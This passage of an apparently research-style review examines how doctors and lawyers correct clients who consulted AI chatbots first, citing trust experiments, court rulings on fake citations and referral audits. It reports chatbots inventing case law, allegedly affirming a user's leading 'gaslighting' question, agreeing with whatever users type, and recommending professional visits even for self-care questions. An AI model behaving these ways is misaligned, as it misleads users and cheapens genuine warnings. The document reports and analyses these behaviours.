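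A participant who insisted on the lung scan could have been reasonable. Madanay and colleagues gave no accuracy figures for the radiologist or the AI. Someone who weighted both readings equally would put the risk of cancer at about 6%, halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges. The report recommended an immediate scan at that level of risk.

### When the doctor asks for the AI's opinion

*When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Penn State study, examines how trust in a doctor changes when an AI disagrees with them. In the experiment, 135 American adults had an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", a language model playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered to ask an AI assistant for a second opinion. The assistant then either agreed or disagreed with Dr. Alex.

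Disagreement made participants see more medical uncertainty, and those who saw more uncertainty tended to trust the doctor less. Agreement made the recommendation more credible, but also made the doctor seem lazier. (Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* attributes this impression to disagreement, which contradicts the paper's abstract.) Disagreement had an especially strong effect on perceived uncertainty among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. This belief may well be common among clients who consult AI first.

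Patients can reasonably feel less certain when two advisers disagree, so the result doesn't show that they were misled. The situation also differs from a visit by a patient who has already consulted AI, because Dr. Alex asked for the second opinion. A doctor may look less competent when contradicted by a tool they chose to consult than when contradicted by a chatbot on the patient's phone.

### ChatGPT's advice and lawyers' advice

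In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments on legal advice with 288 people in total. They wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, based on real questions from an online forum, and got one answer to each from ChatGPT and one from a specialist lawyer. In the first experiment, 100 participants each read nine answers by ChatGPT and nine by lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each.

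| | ChatGPT's answers | Lawyers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants not told who wrote them | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Participants told who wrote them | 7.42 | 7.30 |

Participants who didn't know the source preferred ChatGPT's answers, and a second experiment with 78 new participants had the same result (7.08 against 6.82). Among those who knew the source, the remaining difference could be due to chance. Labeling advice as a lawyer's seems to have removed ChatGPT's advantage without giving the lawyers one, but the statistical evidence that the labels changed the gap is weak.

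In the third experiment, 110 other people tried to tell which answers came from lawyers. Given one answer of each kind, they would have picked the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' but harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. Lawyers also tend to hedge, partly because a client can sue them for negligence.

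The researchers did not check whether the advice was correct. One question came from someone whose council had rejected a coloured metal fence. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer explained that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets the general rules, which limit its height but not its colour or material, except in places such as conservation areas. Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

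No participant saw a lawyer contradict ChatGPT on the same question, so these experiments don't directly test whether clients accept a lawyer's correction. But they suggest that lawyers can't rely on their title to settle a disagreement. The next section describes a client who dismissed her lawyer after consulting a chatbot.

A medical experiment also found that laypeople preferred AI answers when they couldn't tell who had written them. According to PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers.

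### How to correct the client

In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, 201 of 222 patients said that a physician whose reading of a scan differs from the AI's should fully explain why.

Pesapane and colleagues tested whether a written explanation helps when AI and a radiologist disagree. They randomly assigned 600 women having routine mammograms in Milan to imagine receiving one of four reports. EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography* says that when the two disagreed and the report gave no explanation, trust in the radiologist fell from 90.1 to 73.0 on a 100-point scale, the share of women who felt anxious rose from 16% to 58%, and the share who wanted a second opinion rose from 8.7% to 50%. When the report included a note putting the AI's result in context, only 25.3% were anxious and trust stayed largely intact.

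That is a large improvement for a short note, but it measures how reassured women feel, not how accurately they judge who is right. The same note would presumably calm a woman whose radiologist had missed a tumour the AI had found. An explanation helps a patient judge who is right only if it concerns her own scan, for example by pointing out that the suspicious spot was already there five years ago and hasn't grown.

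The Penn State team also gives advice on wording that its experiment did not test. Cheng Chen suggests that doctors mention the disagreement indirectly, by saying one of their tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring together. S. Shyam Sundar suggests explaining why the AI might be wrong, for instance because its data came mostly from white Western patients and this patient is not Western. Chen's wording wouldn't work with a client who already knows what the AI said, but Sundar's would if the reason is true in that case.

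In experiments with written scenarios, Schaffernak and colleagues (2026) found that people accepted a physician's use of AI more readily when the physician visibly kept the final decision. A doctor who uses AI to respond to advice a patient got from a chatbot should therefore probably also explain what they concluded from the examination.

PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports an experiment in which how intuitive the advice seemed mattered more than whether it came from a human nurse or an AI. Clients may therefore find a true correction hard to accept if it seems counterintuitive. For example, a patient with back pain and a numb leg may find a chatbot's theory about the spine more intuitive than an expert's explanation that the numbness comes from a nerve at the knee.

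Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared three sources of the same correction. They had 120 adults chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later a web page, Drew or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. Belief in it fell by 2.61 points on a seven-point scale after the web page's correction, 2.79 after Drew's and 3.00 after Dr. Kerry's. The differences between sources could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out modest real differences.

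Participants believed the corrections, but they probably had little attachment to a claim about spinach that they had heard a few minutes earlier. Dr. Kerry was also a chatbot rather than a human expert, so the experiment shows only that giving a chatbot an expert's title added little.

The source of the correction made more difference to what people thought of Drew. They rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, and about 4.8 when the web page or Dr. Kerry corrected it. A doctor could try to get a patient's chatbot to correct itself by asking the patient to add the examination findings to the conversation. If the chatbot then changes its answer, the patient doesn't have to choose between it and the doctor. But chatbots sometimes agree with whatever the user types, so the change would be weak evidence that the doctor is right. The patient might also trust the chatbot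 just as much next time.

None of these experiments tested the common advice to begin by acknowledging what the AI got right.

### Whether the correction lasts

Sen and Lee measured belief in the same session as the correction, and nobody checked again a month later. Older research on memory gives some reason for concern. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes the continued influence effect, in which a false claim keeps shaping people's reasoning after they are told it is false. For example, a patient might accept that the disc is not causing the numb leg and still avoid exercise for fear of damaging the disc.

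In the same paper, talking to an AI reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not give them a lasting ability to recognise it. If an expert's corrections work the same way, a client may give up one wrong belief and be just as likely to accept the next. A client can also go home and ask the chatbot again, which participants in a 15-minute experiment had no reason to do.

Clients may be more willing to accept a correction from an expert with whom they have a good relationship. Sen and Lee cite earlier research in which corrections from people close to the recipient worked better than those from more distant sources, and the effects were still present weeks later. This might help a family doctor or teacher more than a specialist whom the client meets once.

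### Imagined cases and real clients

The participants in the screening experiments had no nodule or lump, had never met the doctor, and faced no consequences for a bad choice. They could ask for an extra scan without having to undergo it, so these experiments may overstate how many people would insist on one. Some of the Italian answers are hard to take literally. For example, 38.7% of the women said they would consider legal action even without any disagreement between the AI and the radiologist.

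In *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, women with a previous abnormal mammogram were more willing than other women to have further tests when the AI and the radiologist disagreed. When only the AI recommended further tests, their odds of agreeing were about 11 times as high, though this estimate is very imprecise (2.5 to 46 times). Madanay and colleagues expect that people at higher risk of lung cancer would likewise find it harder to accept a radiologist's advice to have less testing than the AI recommended.

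Participants in the screening experiments also received the AI's opinion and the doctor's together. Real clients have had time to get attached to the chatbot's answer and may resist correction more. In the Sichuan trial, Chen and colleagues found that patients offered the chatbot were less likely to say they would fully comply with the doctor's advice, but nobody knew in which of those visits the doctor contradicted the chatbot.

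### When the client is right to resist

Clients who resist an expert's corrections miss some good ones but also avoid some mistaken ones. In the worked example from the second section, the expert corrects a wrong belief in 11% of cases and contradicts a right one in 6.4%. If clients always accept the expert's view, they end up right 84.6% of the time. If they accept a random half of the expert's corrections, good and mistaken alike, the figure is 82.3%. If they accept 90% of the good corrections and only half of the mistaken ones, it rises to 86.7%. Clients who can tell good corrections from bad can therefore do better than those who accept them all.

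Some clients would be better off resisting the expert's correction even without that skill. In Henan, ChatGPT-4o diagnosed far more accurately than the primary care physicians, so a patient who gave up its diagnosis whenever the physician disagreed would usually have been making a mistake.

Most of these experiments can't show whether people were right to resist the expert's correction. Madanay and colleagues did not say whether the radiologist or the AI had measured the nodule correctly, and Schneiders and colleagues did not grade the legal advice. Sen and Lee used claims known to be false, but they did not test a case where Dr. Kerry wrongly "corrected" a true one.

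An earlier experiment suggests that people given a second opinion find it hard to reject an AI's advice only when it is wrong. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), participants made decisions with an AI's recommendation and a second opinion, which the researchers attributed either to other people or to another AI. The second opinion made participants less likely to follow the recommendation when it was wrong, but also when it was right. The stated source made no difference. The second opinions did not come from professionals, whose views might carry more weight.

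Clients could probably be more selective about which corrections they resist if the expert gave them evidence they could check instead of another opinion. A doctor can test the nerve at the knee to show a patient where the problem lies, a lawyer can show a client the paragraph on fences in the planning rules, and a teacher can drop two objects of different weights. Such evidence can also show that the expert was wrong. If the nerve at the knee is healthy, the doctor has a reason to reconsider the patient's theory about the spine.

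## Court records: lawyers and the AI research of their clients

Courts keep unusually clear records of experts who failed to catch a client's AI error. Anyone can look up a citation, and the opposing side has a reason to do so. When a fake case turns up, the judge can order the lawyer to explain in writing where it came from, whereas nobody could make the doctors in the Sichuan trial explain why they had ordered a particular scan.

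Judges also have to decide what the lawyer believed, because the law treats dishonesty more severely than carelessness. Their findings help distinguish deference from accommodation, because a lawyer who believed that a client's citation was real did not file it merely to keep the client happy. Lawyers facing punishment have a motive to claim an honest mistake, so their explanations need support from other evidence.

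### Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank

Hamad Al-Haroun sued Qatar National Bank and a related company for £89.4 million over alleged breaches of a financing agreement. In April 2025 Mrs Justice Dias of the High Court in London gave the defendants more time to file evidence, and Al-Haroun asked her to set that order aside. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, each submitted a witness statement that cited earlier cases. Dias refused the request in May. Her judicial assistant had checked the 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the others did not contain the words quoted from them or were irrelevant to the application.

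The High Court investigated how this had happened and ruled in June on this case and the separate Ayinde case together. Sharp (2025) recounts in *Ayinde v Haringey* that Al-Haroun had done the legal research himself with public AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources, and had complete confidence in it. Hussain relied on the research without checking it.

The court accepted that Hussain had not known the citations were fake. Good evidence besides his own word supported this: one of the fake decisions was attributed to Dias herself, so trying to deceive her with it was bound to fail. Hussain therefore deferred to his client in the strict sense of believing the client's research. The judgment does not record whether he knew that some of it came from AI.

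If Hussain had looked up three of the 45 citations at random, he would have had a 79% chance of finding at least one case that did not exist. Looking up five would have raised the chance to 93%. He could have done this without special knowledge, using the National Archives' database of court judgments, which is open to everyone.

A barrister had also seen the documents. According to Hussain's side, the barrister advised against making the application but did not point out that the citations were fake. Nobody had taken a note of the advice, and those involved disagreed about exactly what it was. If Hussain's side is right, the advice about the application was sound, but a barrister who thinks an application is hopeless for other reasons may see no need to look up the cases. The application went ahead, and the judgment doesn't explain why. Hussain may have gone along with his client, Al-Haroun,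 on whether to apply, even though he sincerely believed the citations were real.

Sharp wrote that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on AI research by other people, just as they are responsible for the work of a trainee or for information from the internet. It applies even if the client never mentioned AI. The court found it "extraordinary that the lawyer was relying on the client" for the accuracy of legal research, when the client should have been relying on the lawyer.

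The court did not start contempt proceedings, which would have required that Hussain knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. It referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, to which he had already reported himself. It did not refer the barrister, who had not put the material before the court.

The same regulator had warned in November 2023 that chatbots produce plausible but incorrect results, and the court concluded that publishing guidance was not enough. A general reminder of responsibility also had little effect on the Chinese physicians in the earlier experiment.

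### The Cohen citations

Michael Cohen, a former lawyer for Donald Trump and others, had served a prison sentence for tax evasion and other crimes and lost his licence to practise. In late 2023 he was under court supervision, and his lawyer, David Schwartz, drafted a request to end it early. Cohen showed the draft to another lawyer, Danya Perry, who suggested citing a few cases in which courts had granted such requests. Cohen passed the suggestion on, then emailed Schwartz three cases with summaries, which he had got from Google Bard, a chatbot that he took for a "super-charged search engine". None of the cases existed, but Schwartz filed them four days later.

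In his opinion in *United States of America v. Michael Cohen*, Judge Furman (2024) explains why Schwartz did not check the cases. Schwartz thought Perry had found them and trusted them because of her reputation. He told the court that he would have researched them if he had known they came from Cohen, and Furman believed him.

Schwartz thus trusted a chatbot's output as if it were a respected colleague's work. Experts can discount AI advice, as the Danish physicians did, only if they know it came from AI, and Cohen's emails did not say where the cases came from. An expert who does not know the source may check the material less carefully than they should, even if the client did not mean to hide anything.

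Cohen had no access to the databases that lawyers use and expected Schwartz to check what he sent. Each of them reasonably thought that someone better placed had checked it or would check it. The same could happen between patients and doctors if a patient mentions a chatbot's idea only to have it checked, and the doctor assumes that it came from another clinic.

The prosecutors also missed the fake cases when they wrote their reply. Perry, who then joined the case as Cohen's lawyer, caught the error and told the court that she had been unable to verify the cases.

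The fake citations were hard to spot by reading because they supported a true claim, that judges sometimes end supervision early. Perry cited many real cases in which they had. A lawyer who asks only whether a citation sounds plausible will miss an error like this, just as doctors in the painkiller experiment were reassured by a coherent story.

In March 2024 Furman called Schwartz's conduct negligent, "perhaps even grossly negligent", but did not punish him. Because the court itself had raised the possibility of sanctions, it could impose them only if Schwartz had acted in bad faith. Furman did not punish Cohen either, because a client is entitled to rely on his lawyer's judgment. For unrelated reasons, he refused to end Cohen's supervision.

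### Other false material from clients

Clients may have contributed to at least two more filings. *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* was a family dispute over a winery, heard by a federal court in Oregon. Over five months, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs containing a total of 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. The Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) says that one of the clients, whom the court described as a "serial self-represented litigator", may have helped to generate them with an AI tool. The lawyers had not checked any of the citations in a standard legal database.

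In December 2025 the court fined the lead lawyer $15,500 and ordered payment of the other side's legal fees. It also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, a far worse result than Cohen's, because the evidence suggested that the client had taken part. *Use of AI hallucinated cases results in 100K in penalties and dismissal*, from the Canadian law firm Gardiner Roberts, presents the case as a warning to clients who hope to save on legal fees by having AI draft court documents.

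According to the legal-data company Vaquill (2026), the court also objected that, after the fake cases were discovered, the lawyers deleted them but kept the statements of law they had supported. The court called this a coverup. An expert correcting a client's belief could make a similar mistake by removing a made-up source but leaving the conclusion alone.

In the other filing, a Texas lawyer told a court that his client had played a significant part in drafting a document with false AI material. Belanger (2025) reports in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* that the court put the client on the stand. The lawyer explained that the client was not an attorney and had only been helping him "with the theories of the case". He was sanctioned in November 2025.

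In two of the four documented filings, *Al-Haroun* and *Cohen*, judges accepted that the clients had supplied the fake cases. The clients' part in the Oregon and Texas filings is less certain. The true number of such filings is probably higher, because the people who collect these cases have not sorted them by where the lawyer got the text.

The main collection is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin. It covers court decisions around the world in which a party relied on false material from AI. Vaquill found 2,184 decisions in it in October 2026, 1,492 of them American. The database records which party used AI and, if known, which tool, but not whether a client supplied the material. Charlotin lists Cohen among people who represented themselves, even though Cohen's lawyer filed the motion. A researcher who selected only the cases involving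 lawyers would therefore miss one of the clearest examples of a lawyer filing a client's AI research.

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) covers 114 American cases involving lawyers, drawn from the same database. Ninety percent of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn sorted the cases by the lawyer's side, firm size and AI tool, but not by who had done the research. Small firms may have fewer people to check a client's work, but many of these lawyers had used AI themselves.

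Lawyers' explanations suggest that clients are the source in only a minority of the known cases. Koebler and Roscoe (2025) collected explanations from court files in *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* and found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants. Belanger reviewed 23 cases in which courts had imposed sanctions and found much the same, though some lawyers blamed clients. But lawyers may be reluctant to accuse a client who is still paying them, and their communications with clients are usually confidential. Some of the filings that lawyers blamed on haste or a bad internet connection may have begun with an email from a client.

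### Why the cases cannot give a catch rate

Even a complete count of these filings would not show how often lawyers catch their clients' errors, because judges don't hear about the citations that lawyers look up, cannot find and delete. The same four known filings would remain if clients had brought lawyers eight pieces of faulty research and the lawyers had stopped half of them, or if clients had brought 4,000 and the lawyers had stopped 99.9%.

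Court records also leave out errors that everyone misses. The prosecutors in Cohen's case had good reason to look for weaknesses in the motion, yet they overlooked the fake cases. If Perry had not joined the case, the motion might have failed on its merits without anyone discovering them. These records show that lawyers sometimes include a client's AI errors in court filings, but they don't show how often this happens.

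By Vaquill's count, American entries in the database involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and there were 361 for 2026 by mid-October. This growth does not show that lawyers are checking less. Lawyers and clients are using AI more, and opponents and judges have learned to look for its mistakes. Either change would increase the number of entries even if lawyers had become more careful.

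Researchers could measure the catch rate directly by hiring lawyers to review a client's file that includes a research memo with a few invented cases, then counting how many lawyers looked the cases up. This would cost much less than sending an actor through a whole lawsuit, because each lawyer would need only an hour or two. A law firm could do something similar by recording every citation its clients supply and whether each one was genuine.

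Lawyers would probably catch fake cases more reliably than other legal errors. Belanger describes a lawyer who, to avoid paying the opponents who had found the mistakes, argued that typing a citation into a legal database takes 7.6 seconds. At that speed, checking all 45 citations in *Al-Haroun* would have taken less than six minutes. But a quick search shows only that a case exists. A lawyer has to read the case to find out whether it supports the client's argument, and many of the citations in *Al-Haroun* were to real cases that did not.

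### Nippon Life v OpenAI

A lawyer can also give a client the right answer and fail to persuade them. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America describes such a failure in detail in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in an Illinois federal court in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit*, 2026). Most of its account is so far only an allegation.

Graciela Dela Torre made a disability insurance claim. According to the Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*, Nippon says that she settled it in January 2024, gave up any further claims and agreed to a permanent dismissal of her lawsuit. About a year later she was still dissatisfied and wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer explained that she couldn't because the settlement was final.

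Dela Torre then allegedly uploaded her correspondence with the lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted" (manipulated into doubting her own judgment). Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* reports that ChatGPT answered yes. She dismissed her lawyers and tried to reopen the case on her own. The National Law Review reports that ChatGPT allegedly produced an argument that her former lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page.

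The court refused to reopen the case on 13 February 2025, so the lawyer's advice on that point was right. But the account of what ChatGPT told Dela Torre comes from Nippon, which has money at stake. It is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. It accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement contract and helping her abuse the court process.

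Dela Torre used ChatGPT to check advice her lawyer had already given her, as some patients do with their doctors' advice, so she was not an AI-primed client when she received it. If Nippon's account is accurate, she also asked ChatGPT a leading question. A neutral question, such as whether a court can reopen a case after a permanent dismissal, might well have produced an answer closer to the lawyer's. ChatGPT also had no way to ask the lawyer about the letters, although it could read them.

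It isn't clear how much ChatGPT changed her mind. The complaint, as quoted in the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, says ChatGPT "encouraged and reinforced" her desire to challenge the settlement, so even by Nippon's account she already wanted to. ChatGPT may have persuaded her that her lawyer was wrong, or it may mainly have helped her act on a decision she would have made anyway.

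She also had good reason to want a second opinion, because a lawyer suspected of pressuring a client into a settlement is not a neutral judge of that complaint. Another lawyer could have asked her about the signing, looked at the documents and told her whether she had any remedy. But a client who has just lost a disability dispute may not be able to pay another lawyer.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. Its main argument was that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and cannot practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The court had not ruled when the technology company Jetstream Security wrote about the case soon afterwards. If OpenAI wins on that argument, the court may never examine what ChatGPT wrote to Dela Torre or whether it changed her decision.

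Like the fake citations, the case is a selected example, because nobody has a reason to sue when a client asks ChatGPT about a settlement, learns that the lawyer was right and drops the matter.

### What disputed advice costs

Nippon says that Dela Torre filed 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena, all with ChatGPT's help, and that it spent $300,000 responding. That is about $10,000 per document, though the sum probably covered other work as well, since the complaint says that she also used ChatGPT to bring a new lawsuit. A person with a chatbot can produce a motion in minutes, while the opposing company has to pay someone to read it, check its citations and reply. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns businesses to prepare for more lawsuits of this kind.

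False AI citations also take up courts' resources. Belanger quotes a federal judge in Texas, Marina Garcia Marmolejo, who said that her busy court had few resources to spare for finding false AI citations or working out how other judges had dealt with them. Another judge, Nancy Miller, rejected the argument about 7.6 seconds because the duty to correct fake citations never passes to the opponent or the court.

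When the client still has a lawyer, the lawyer has to read the AI's work before anyone else does. A client who pays by the hour pays for that reading, so 40 pages from a chatbot may cost more than asking the lawyer the question. Lawyers who work for a fixed fee or a share of the winnings, and charities that charge nothing, can't bill for the extra time, so they have a reason to skim the document. Neither the lawyers' complaints nor the British reports of growing AI-written paperwork include an estimate of the hours involved.

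The American lawyers quoted in the first section mostly complained about clients who overrate their claims after using ChatGPT, a problem that rarely appears in court records. Such a client may turn down a fair settlement and lose at trial, but the judgment won't include the reason the settlement failed. Losing also doesn't prove that the client was wrong to go to trial, because good claims sometimes lose.

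A survey like the one by Murray and colleagues could measure how often lawyers give in to clients they still think are wrong. Lawyers probably have less freedom than doctors to give in. English solicitors may put forward only properly arguable arguments, whether to a court or to anyone else, while a doctor who orders a doubtful scan to satisfy a patient seldom has to justify it to a judge. A lawyer is supposed to refuse a hopeless claim even if the client insists, but the client can then file it without a lawyer, as Dela Torre did.

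## Human experts as the safeguard for AI assistants

In *Al-Haroun*, the court held a solicitor responsible for errors in legal research that his client had done partly with AI. Companies that make AI assistants, and some lawmakers, also count on professionals to catch such errors, though few of those professionals have agreed to do it.

### What developers' rules require

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to users outside most of Europe, people should not rely on ChatGPT's output "as a substitute for professional advice". If they do and are harmed, the terms limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or what they paid in the previous year, whichever is more, as far as the law allows. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add that its products are not meant for diagnosing or treating illness. OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week.

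OpenAI has also reworded its rule on licensed advice. In 2025 it prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, instead prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional. A company that sells a legal chatbot has to involve a lawyer, but someone who asks ChatGPT about their own lawsuit doesn't break this rule. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, explains that even under the 2025 wording, ChatGPT continued to answer legal and medical questions as before.

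Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review any recommendation about someone's symptoms, treatment or legal case, and to have the authority to change it, before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. A clinic or law firm that uses Claude can arrange this review, but a patient using Claude alone at home has no reviewer. The policy exempts general information and help in understanding advice that a qualified person has already given. In education, the review requirement covers marking exams that decide admission or graduation, but not a chatbot's opinion of a pupil's essay.

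Chen and colleagues describe the cautious habits that developers train into their models as a self-imposed substitute for regulation, because nobody reviews general chatbots before release the way regulators review medical products. One of these habits is referring users to a professional.

### Whether assistants still refer people to professionals

Audits of this habit seem at first to contradict each other. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave four models 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers about mental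 health from 41 models.

| Audit | Answers that disclaimed medical expertise | Answers that advised seeing a professional |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | 0.97% | Not counted |
| Reis and colleagues, models tested in July 2025 | Not counted separately | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues, 2026 | 11% | 85% |

Sharma and colleagues counted only statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" and deliberately excluded advice to consult a doctor. The widely quoted fall they reported, from 26.3% in 2022, is therefore a fall in disclaimers, not referrals. The 2022 figure also comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Recent models seldom mention their own limits, but they usually tell people to see a professional.

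AI assistants may recommend seeing a professional too often for the advice to carry much weight. In the study by Reis and colleagues, two raters judged 77 of the 227 questions suitable for self-care or a delayed visit, but three of the four models still recommended that most of those patients see a professional. The wording did become more urgent for serious cases, which is what a patient most needs. But people who see the same advice under every answer may stop noticing it.

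Flathers and colleagues also wrote each case in three ways, as a clinician, a relative or the patient might describe it. The models advised seeing a professional in 95% of answers to patients and relatives and in 66% of answers to clinicians. (These figures are approximate. A language model did the counting, and human coders who checked a sample often disagreed about what counted as a referral.)

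The content of the advice changed too. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug American regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When simply asked what they would recommend, the models named it in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. So a doctor who enters a patient's case into the same chatbot may get quite different advice from what the patient got, and wrongly conclude that the patient misread the chatbot's answer.

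### What the law asks of the expert

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known law on human oversight of AI, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must stay aware of the danger of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

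These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, in force since July 2026 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, which include many medical devices.

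Even then, Article 14 won't help a doctor whose patient has asked a general chatbot about a numb leg. The Act classifies a system mostly by its maker's intended purpose, and OpenAI states that its services are not meant for diagnosis. Regulators might not accept that statement from a company that promotes health features. But the Act also doesn't treat the patient's private use of the chatbot as deployment, and the doctor isn't using it at all.

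The doctor also lacks what Article 14 is supposed to provide. An overseer in a hospital knows which system is running, has had some training in its faults and can switch it off. A doctor whose patient consulted AI first never agreed to oversee it, often does not know which model the patient used, and usually sees only its conclusion. If the conclusion is wrong, the doctor can tell the patient but has no established way to tell the AI company.

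California's law AB 3030 relies on professionals more directly. Since 2025, it has required health facilities that send patients AI-written messages about their care to disclose that AI wrote them and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read the message first. Lawmakers evidently assumed that a professional's reading makes the warning unnecessary. The experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that. The law also does not cover chatbots that patients find for themselves.

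English lawyers have a clear duty to check a client's AI research, as *Al-Haroun* confirmed. That is reasonable for citations, which anyone can look up, but doctors have no public database to check a diagnosis against.

### The premises of the argument

The argument for treating human experts as a backstop is that developers can release an AI assistant that sometimes makes mistakes, because someone better qualified will correct them. For this to work, the client must see an expert and tell them what the assistant said, the expert must judge the matter independently, and the client must accept the expert's judgment.

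Surveys show that many patients don't disclose their use of AI, and experiments suggest that clients find some corrections hard to accept, especially advice to have less testing. Using human experts as a safeguard also depends on clients reaching an expert whose judgement is independent of AI.

### Clients who never reach an expert

American court records are a good place to look for people who use AI instead of a professional, because they show whether each party has a lawyer. Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). For almost two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year, when there were 41,490 such cases, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before 2023.

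Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in disputes such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts, and hardly appeared in patent cases. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through an AI-text detector, which flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Their sample probably underrepresented complaints by people without lawyers, so the share among those complaints may be higher.

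The number of cases with lawyers stayed about the same, so these figures do not show that people are leaving their lawyers. They suggest that many of the new litigants would otherwise not have sued. For these people, AI did not remove an expert's check, because they would never have had one. Some may have had good claims but no money for a lawyer. Others may have had claims that a lawyer would have advised them to drop, and the first professional to look for errors in those claims was the opponent's lawyer or the judge.

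Their results don't show which group is larger. Among cases that ended within six months, judges dismissed about 60% before AI arrived and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. The new cases therefore look no weaker than the old ones, though cases seldom succeeded in either period.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes that AI explains the increase. Filings by people without lawyers began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and household debt was growing. In 2025 the federal government also cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, leaving people to sue for themselves. According to the critique, the share without lawyers had already risen from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, which Shah and Levy treat as part of a stable trend. The critique also questions the AI detector, although the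 count of cases does not depend on it.

Shah and Levy say they cannot prove that AI caused the rise. *The New Pro Se* found almost the same increase, from 11.33% to 16.94%, in about 2.8 million federal filings, and the increase persisted after adjustment for earlier trends. That makes it less likely that the old trend simply continued, but a second study of the same courts can't rule out other changes that happened at the same time. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports that Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, counted 49% more employment suits by people without lawyers in 2025.

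A client can also leave an expert who has given the right answer, as Graciela Dela Torre did. Nippon says she then filed 74 documents in two lawsuits with ChatGPT's help, according to Bloomberg Law.

The best figure for medicine comes from KFF, which found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a professional. Some of the other 42% presumably didn't need to. Pupils see their teachers whether or not they have asked a chatbot, so this part of the argument is probably strongest in schools.

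### Whether the expert's judgement is independent

An expert who hears the client's theory first may anchor on it, and one who checks it with a model similar to the client's may get the same error. In the American Medical Association's survey, 66% of physicians said they used some form of AI at work in 2024, up from 38% the year before. The share has probably grown since. But much of this use was paperwork, such as writing visit notes, which leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. There seems to be no survey of how many experts check a client's AI advice with another AI.

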